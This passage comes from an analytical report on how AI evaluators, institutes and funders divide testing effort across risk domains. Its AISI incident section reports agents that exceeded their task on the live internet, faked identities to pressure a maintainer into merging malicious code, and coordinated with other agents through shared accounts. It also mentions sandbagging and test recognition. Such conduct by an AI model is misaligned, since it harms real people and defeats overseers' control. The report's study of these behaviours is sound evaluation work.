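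Tests of a model's tendencies now take up a large part of these documents. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chapters on alignment and on how easily people can monitor the model run from page 20 to page 70, before the tracked capabilities. UK AISI and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, contributed to the alignment tests. Page counts are a crude measure of effort, but they suggest that how to divide the budget between biology and cyber security is no longer the only important choice. A week spent checking whether a model hides its abilities can make clean results in every capability domain more believable.

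### How much an expert exercise can settle

Anthropic's biology exercise for Mythos 5.2 shows what deep testing can reveal. Expert teams had 16 hours to work with the model on one of two scenarios, involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants whose views Anthropic reports, 27 thought they could not have finished in time without the model. Those 32 participants alone worked about 512 hours if each used the full 16.

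The same exercise gave reasons for reassurance. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model helped a great deal with reading the literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. This combination of speed and poor judgement matters a lot for anyone trying to turn a plan into a weapon, and a multiple-choice test would not have revealed it.

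Still, the teams had serious problems with the software and tools around the model. Some of the low scores may therefore be due more to the test setup than to the model's limits, as when a low-budget cyber test underrated GPT-4 Turbo. Spending hundreds of expert hours on a domain does not guarantee good elicitation, and a smaller trial run might have caught these problems first.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 probably falls below the company's second biology threshold, but asks what score would have put it above. He also thinks the method might not give advance warning of a sudden improvement. In his view, Anthropic's judgements about its thresholds usually turn out well but rest on an overall impression of the data. If so, a deeper test improves that impression but doesn't make the decision easier for outsiders to check.

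### Three weeks for an outside tester

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives unusually exact dates for its testing. SecureBio received the model on 26 October, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. That gave it 15 business days with the model, counting the first and last. It did not receive updated versions, closer to the one OpenAI planned to release, until 6 November, which left five business days to test them.

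SecureBio had better access than the query-only kind that outside testers often complain about. OpenAI supplied an unreleased version with no biological safeguards, so refusals did not necessarily hide the model's abilities. SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biology. That fits OpenAI's own results, in which Mowshowitz notes slightly lower scores on tests for the High level and a little progress on those for Critical. The agreement between the two sets of tests gives the finding some support, although a model that recognises tests could produce misleading results on both.

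SecureBio's most useful finding was that, with the separate filtering system switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. Earlier models at the same stage had refused. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness probably never reached the public. Still, specialists found a weakness that a general biology score would not have shown, using a short test for one specific threat and benchmarks they already had.

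### What the EU code asks for

OpenAI no longer answers only to its own list of tracked risks. In May 2026, it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how it meets new legal requirements, including the EU's code of practice and a California law on transparency in advanced AI. The framework covers the four risks specified in the EU code. One of these is harmful manipulation, a subject OpenAI had dropped thirteen months earlier when it removed persuasion from its main framework. But that older framework is still the foundation for the company's work on the most serious risks, and the GPT-6.2 system card does not list manipulation among the tracked capabilities or explain how OpenAI assessed it.

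The EU code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess all four specified risks. They must also look for others by listing possible threats to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then working out which could be systemic, using what they know about the model, similar models and past incidents. The code also calls for open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, because a fixed set of benchmarks cannot provide this.

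Appendix 3.2 of the code requires testers to elicit a model's abilities with methods that are at least state of the art. These methods must reduce the risk of missing an ability or being deceived by a model that underperforms on purpose. Examples include more computing power during the test, better scaffolds and tools, prompt engineering and fine-tuning. At a minimum, testers must match what realistic attackers could draw out of the model, if attackers are part of the threat, and the tools and software people are likely to use with it.

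The first of these minimums is close to Redwood Research's comparison between testers and attackers, and to the aim in OpenAI's framework. It helps little with loss of control, where there may be no attacker to match. For that risk, the code relies on realistic conditions and on testers' ability to detect deception. This standard is harder to verify.

Under the code, evaluation teams should also have enough computing for long, parallel and repeated runs, and engineers who can find software faults and refusals that wrongly lower a score. The code's usual testing period is 20 business days. SecureBio had 15 with GPT-6.2 Astra, though OpenAI's own staff may have had longer. Companies must normally bring in qualified independent evaluators too, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or they search early and find nobody suitable.

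Between full assessments, companies can run lighter tests, such as automated ones, that do not have to meet the standards for elicitation and resources. A company chooses when to run them, for example after a certain amount of time or training. If the results are worrying, it must widen or deepen the assessment, or carry out a full one. Light tests cannot replace the full assessment before a new model goes on the market.

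The code sets a minimum for both how many risks a company tests and how deeply it tests them. In the earlier worked example, a deep test took six team-weeks, so deep tests of four risks would take 24, twice the available budget. An evaluator limited to 12 team-weeks would have to choose between coverage and depth, but under the code, a company that can afford to build such models is expected to find the other 12. This is a fair demand on the largest developers. The code is less helpful for dividing effort beyond the four risks, because a company has wide discretion over which additional risks count as systemic, and each one it adds requires another demanding assessment.

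Outsiders will find it hard to tell how well companies meet these standards, because the detailed model reports go to the European Commission's AI Office and the public receives summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so it has had little time to establish through enforcement how much elicitation counts as state of the art, or whether it would penalize a provider for testing manipulation only lightly.

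## How institutes, independent evaluators and funders divide their effort

Government institutes and independent evaluators decide what to test, but their choice between depth and coverage depends partly on the access developers allow. Developers decide which models the testers get, for how long and with which safeguards switched off.

### The UK institute's choice of risks

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023. From early on, AISI concentrated its misuse work on chemical and biological weapons and cyber attacks. In October 2024, it listed four areas of testing: misuse, effects on individuals and society, systems that act autonomously, and the strength of developers' safeguards.

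UK AISI mainly chose risks with the greatest potential for harm. It also favoured areas where a government has special expertise, such as national security, and areas that other testers were not already covering. Avoiding duplication fits the allocation rule, because a second deep test in the same domain usually reduces danger less than a first test in another. But UK AISI also wants to check companies' claims independently, which means repeating some of their work.

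UK AISI aimed to use more specialised elicitation for risks that involve motivated, well-resourced attackers. It had not decided how much of that work to tailor to each model, because uneven elicitation makes models hard to compare.

It also planned to use deep tests to improve light ones. Studies that compare people working with and without a model take too long to run in every domain, but they can show what level of ability should cause concern. Testers can then watch for that level with cheaper automated tests.

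All this took a lot of skilled labour. By May 2024, AISI had more than 30 technical researchers, and in November it reported that building its sets of tests had taken thousands of hours.

### Deeper in cyber security, wider elsewhere

At the end of 2024 the institute published detailed pre-release evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which it carried out with its American counterpart. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes results in cyber security, coding, reasoning and biological research, along with attempts to get past the models' safeguards.

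The range of subjects in the AI Safety Institute's published work did not shrink after it became the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025, though the new name suggested a narrower mission. Since then, AISI has published studies of AI persuasion, what chatbots tell voters, fraud, and whether models would sabotage safety research. It has also measured how much AI raises productivity at work, which has little to do with dangerous capabilities.

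The balance within that range is uneven. AISI published 41 blog posts between January and 26 October 2026. Judging by their titles and summaries, seven mainly measure how well models attack computer systems. Only two are labelled as the chemical and biological team's work, and both appeared on the same day in October. Three posts each assess the capabilities of one new model (Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3), and all three are about cyber security. But the number of posts is a crude measure of effort, because one post may represent a week's work or a year's, and results about biological weapons may be too sensitive to publish.

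The institute's cyber security tests have become deeper. In 2024 it used capture-the-flag challenges extensively. By March 2026 it was testing seven models on two purpose-built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps.

Even the hardest of these tests can have a short useful life. In December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult range AISI had built. The work was not wasted, because success on such a hard test is strong evidence of danger, but the institute will need a harder range to find out how much further the models' abilities go.

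AISI has therefore moved towards depth in cyber security while adding subjects elsewhere. Its funding helps to explain how it could do both, when a smaller institute would have had to choose sooner. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

### When a deep test reached real people

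On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber evaluation. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, the institute was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

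In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no evidence of real-world harm.

Two of the settings that made this a deep test also made the incident possible. AISI had given the agents open internet access, because a capable human attacker would have it. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, because the filters would have hidden some of the models' abilities. Anyone who thinks testers must match real attackers has a reason to choose the same settings.

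AISI thinks the difficulty of the task also played a part. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear solvable only if the agent went outside its limits. Near-impossible tasks may make models more likely to break rules, although in other runs the agent broke them even with the correct instructions. Tests hard enough to challenge the best models may therefore need closer supervision than easy ones, which would make deep testing more expensive.

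The incident also complicates scoring. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts. The usual formula for repeated attempts assumes the attempts are independent, so it doesn't apply if one run can help the next.

AISI had never seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. A cyber test thus gave the institute some of its best evidence about loss of control. This is an argument for long, open-ended tests, which can reveal dangers outside their own domain. However, AISI discovered the behaviour through general security monitoring, and a tester who looked only at the scores could have missed it.

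AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published by AISI on 1 October, describes the changes that let it resume most of its evaluation work about two months after the incident: it tightened control over internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reassessed how it designs them. In the meantime, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its first model with a Critical rating for cyber security. AISI still did some related work on Astra, and reported in late September that, in simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

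Developers may also become more cautious about what they allow. OpenAI said it would review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and how it identifies higher-risk evaluations. The AI security company Irregular also sees a need for more carefully controlled test environments, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*. AISI could draw on several of its own teams and on Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to make its changes. A small evaluator without that help might have to give up the deepest cyber tests.

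### Seventeen days without new models

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan, the official explanation was that the United States wanted to secure its own systems first. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, offering it only to a group of American organisations. The request came as Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

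The US government dropped the request in October, according to a newspaper report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). By November AISI was again among the outside testers of a new Anthropic model, Mythos 5.2. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the interruption lasted 17 days. They point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, so another interruption is possible.

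AISI can test a public model after release, but the results come too late to inform the company's release decision. Charnock and colleagues add that public safeguards can hide the full extent of a model's abilities, and that caps on use may leave testers with too few runs for reliable statistics.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to develop work that depends less on early access to models, such as methods for verifying AI systems and for tracing what agents do. They also warn against stretching AISI's technical staff too thinly. Their advice supports depth, but in subjects where a developer or foreign government can't stop the work by withholding a model.

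### The American centre

AISI's American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the US AI Safety Institute, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and recently changed its name again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI.

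The centre has an unusual assignment. NIST says the centre's tasks include assessing American and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. It has therefore published comparisons of Chinese models with American ones. NIST reports results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in cyber security, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. This coverage is fairly broad, but the tests in three of the four subjects measure general ability more than danger.

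In July 2026 the centre and AISI jointly assessed Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, but only for cyber skills. Testers switched off the safeguards on the American models used for comparison to measure their full capabilities. NIST says the two institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted.

The centre also tests models before release. In May 2026 it made agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it was unclear what standards the centre would apply.

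An executive order of 2 June then called for a voluntary framework to give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, the legal publication Lawfare reported in October. Thirty days is about 20 business days, the usual testing period under the EU code. That could be long enough for deep tests in several domains if the government has enough specialists to run them at the same time.

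The public may learn little about the results. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reported in June that officials had told the centre to stop publishing while national security agencies set up a classified process. The Kimi K3 assessment came out the following month, so any ban had an exception for at least one Chinese model. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

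Governments have good reasons to keep the details of an attack secret, but they could publish a list of the domains they tested. Without one, someone who hears that the government had access to a model for 30 days may assume that it checked for every serious danger.

### Specialists working side by side

Independent evaluators mostly specialise. METR concentrates on autonomy and automated AI research, Irregular on cyber security, SecureBio on biology, and Apollo Research on deception and other signs of misalignment.

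Specialisation helps most when access is brief. Four teams working in parallel for three weeks do 12 team-weeks of work. A single team would need 12 weeks of access to do as much, and developers rarely allow anything close to that.

The arrangement leaves gaps, however, if nobody assigns the domains. Suppose four specialist organisations each spend six weeks on a different domain in the worked example, and nobody tests the other two. The expected number of missed dangers would be 0.289, of which 0.2 comes from the two untested domains. Spreading the same 24 team-weeks evenly across all six domains would lower the total to 0.221.

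Specialists should be faster than generalists, and in this example they would match the even spread if they worked about twice as fast. That seems plausible in biology, where a generalist might need months just to learn what to ask. But working even faster than that would help very little, because even perfect tests in four domains leave the 0.2 from the other two.

National institutes have sometimes divided domains among themselves. In a joint exercise on AI agents that AISI described in July 2025, Singapore's institute led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while AISI led the cyber tests. The institutes ran the exercise mainly to improve testing methods and were not trying to clear any model. Shared software also makes it easier to divide the work. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect,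 AISI's open-source testing framework.

### What developers let specialists do

Specialists can test a risk in depth only if developers give them enough access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each specifying how evaluators can reach the model and how much information they get about it.

| Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: testers send queries and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
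| Grey-box: testers also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities behind its choice of words | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| White-box: testers can examine all of the model's internal workings and fine-tune it | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The EU code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues believe their access levels correspond to the code's three standards: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods.

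External evaluators can partly make up for a lack of time if a company shares its internal results and methods. They can then look for the company's blind spots instead of repeating tests it has already run well. But they often can't verify what the company tells them, so they may still want to repeat the most important tests.

Evaluators get very different amounts of time with a model. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, far less than SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra. More time reduces both false alarms and missed dangers, because testers can repeat runs and fix faulty ones. Charnock and colleagues recommend letting evaluators keep using the same version of a model so that others can reproduce their results.

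Developers have some reasons to limit evaluators' access. Access to a model's internal workings can reveal details of its design, and an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. This second risk may be greater with specialists, since rival developers may have to hire the same few experts. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, both use tests from SecureBio. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with safeguards already common in other industries, such as confidentiality agreements.

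### Risks without a clear owner

Chemical weapons can easily be overlooked when evaluators specialise in other risks. OpenAI groups them with biological weapons but relies mainly on biological tests. AISI has a combined chemical and biological team. None of the four independent evaluators described above specialises in chemistry.

Nuclear and radiological risks are harder still for independent evaluators to test. OpenAI stopped tracking them partly because nobody can study nuclear weapons fully without classified information. Governments are therefore best placed to do this testing, but UK AISI's 2024 list of misuse risks included only chemical, biological and cyber threats. A government may be testing nuclear risks in secret, but outsiders would have no way to know whether it was.

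Many researchers study manipulation, but its role in release decisions is less certain. AISI's Human Influence team has run large experiments on persuasion, and the EU code requires companies to assess the risk of manipulation. Yet the known outside tests of GPT-6.2 Astra covered biology, cyber security and alignment, but not manipulation. A large experiment published months after a model's release can improve general understanding, but it comes too late to delay the release.

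Some dangers span several domains. Mythos 5's conduct during the AISI incident combined hacking, deception of real people and cooperation between agents. Specialists in each of these areas could test their own part thoroughly and still miss the combination.

To find these gaps, somebody would have to compare what all the evaluators have covered. The European Commission's AI Office is well placed to do it, because companies that sign the EU code send it detailed reports on their models. The office could then ask for tests in the domains that every company and evaluator has neglected.

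### What funders pay for

Funders influence this division of effort years in advance by deciding which tests get built. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now named Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for tests of AI agents. It says the call helped to fund Cybench, METR's sets of tasks and LAB-Bench, which covers biology research. The British and American institutes later used these tests in their pre-release evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A funder can cover several domains in this way even if each team it supports works on only one.

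A second call, open until at least April 2025, concentrated on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy expected to give between $200,000 and $5 million per project, over six months to two years. One project at the top of that range would use as much money as 25 at the bottom, so funders must also choose between depth and coverage.

Open Philanthropy was particularly interested in four capabilities:

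- doing AI research and development;
- adapting quickly to unfamiliar, hostile environments and mastering them;
- undermining human oversight, for example through scheming or persuasion;
- carrying out cyber attacks, with tests that cover every stage and compare the model with particular kinds of attacker.

It was willing to consider others if applicants could show, with a specific threat model, that a catastrophe would require them.

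Biology is not one of the four, although Open Philanthropy did care about it. Open Philanthropy expected AI to become good at AI research before other kinds of research, because machine learning gives quick feedback and needs little physical work. It therefore saw AI research as an early indicator for biology, chemistry and weapons development. If this is right, a deep test in one domain would give some reassurance about several others. The argument is stronger for AI that does original research by itself than for a model that helps a novice follow known steps, because giving that help may not require much research ability.

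Open Philanthropy preferred tests of specific dangerous skills to tests of general ones, and wanted tasks that would challenge world-class experts and take them days or longer. It wanted a high score to be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm. Very hard tests suit that purpose but are much less useful for showing that a model couldn't cause such harm, because a model that fails a week-long task may still manage an easier one that is dangerous enough. Open Philanthropy partly allowed for this by favouring tests that give partial credit.

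In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy also offered money for research that would help testers divide their budgets. It asked how quickly the returns to better prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning diminish, how these returns vary between models, and when cheap tests can show that an expensive one is needed. Answers would fill two of the main gaps in the simple model, which are how returns to elicitation diminish and how capabilities are linked. In a third part of the call, Open Philanthropy asked for ways to give outside evaluators secure access, which it expected to become harder as developers tightened their security.

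AISI is also a funder. In November 2024 it announced a bounty for new evaluations and agent scaffolds. Its Alignment Project, which has several partners and £27 million in total funding, chose its first 60 projects in February 2026, but these are for alignment research rather than capability tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would prefer AISI not to become a research funder, so that it can concentrate on work others can't do.

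Grants of up to two years may also be a poor match for tests that quickly become too easy for new models. By the time of the second call, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already matched or beaten human performance in two of the five LAB-Bench categories that Open Philanthropy counted. A funder that wants to keep testing a domain in depth may need to pay a team to keep replacing the tests, which leaves less money for domains that have no tests.
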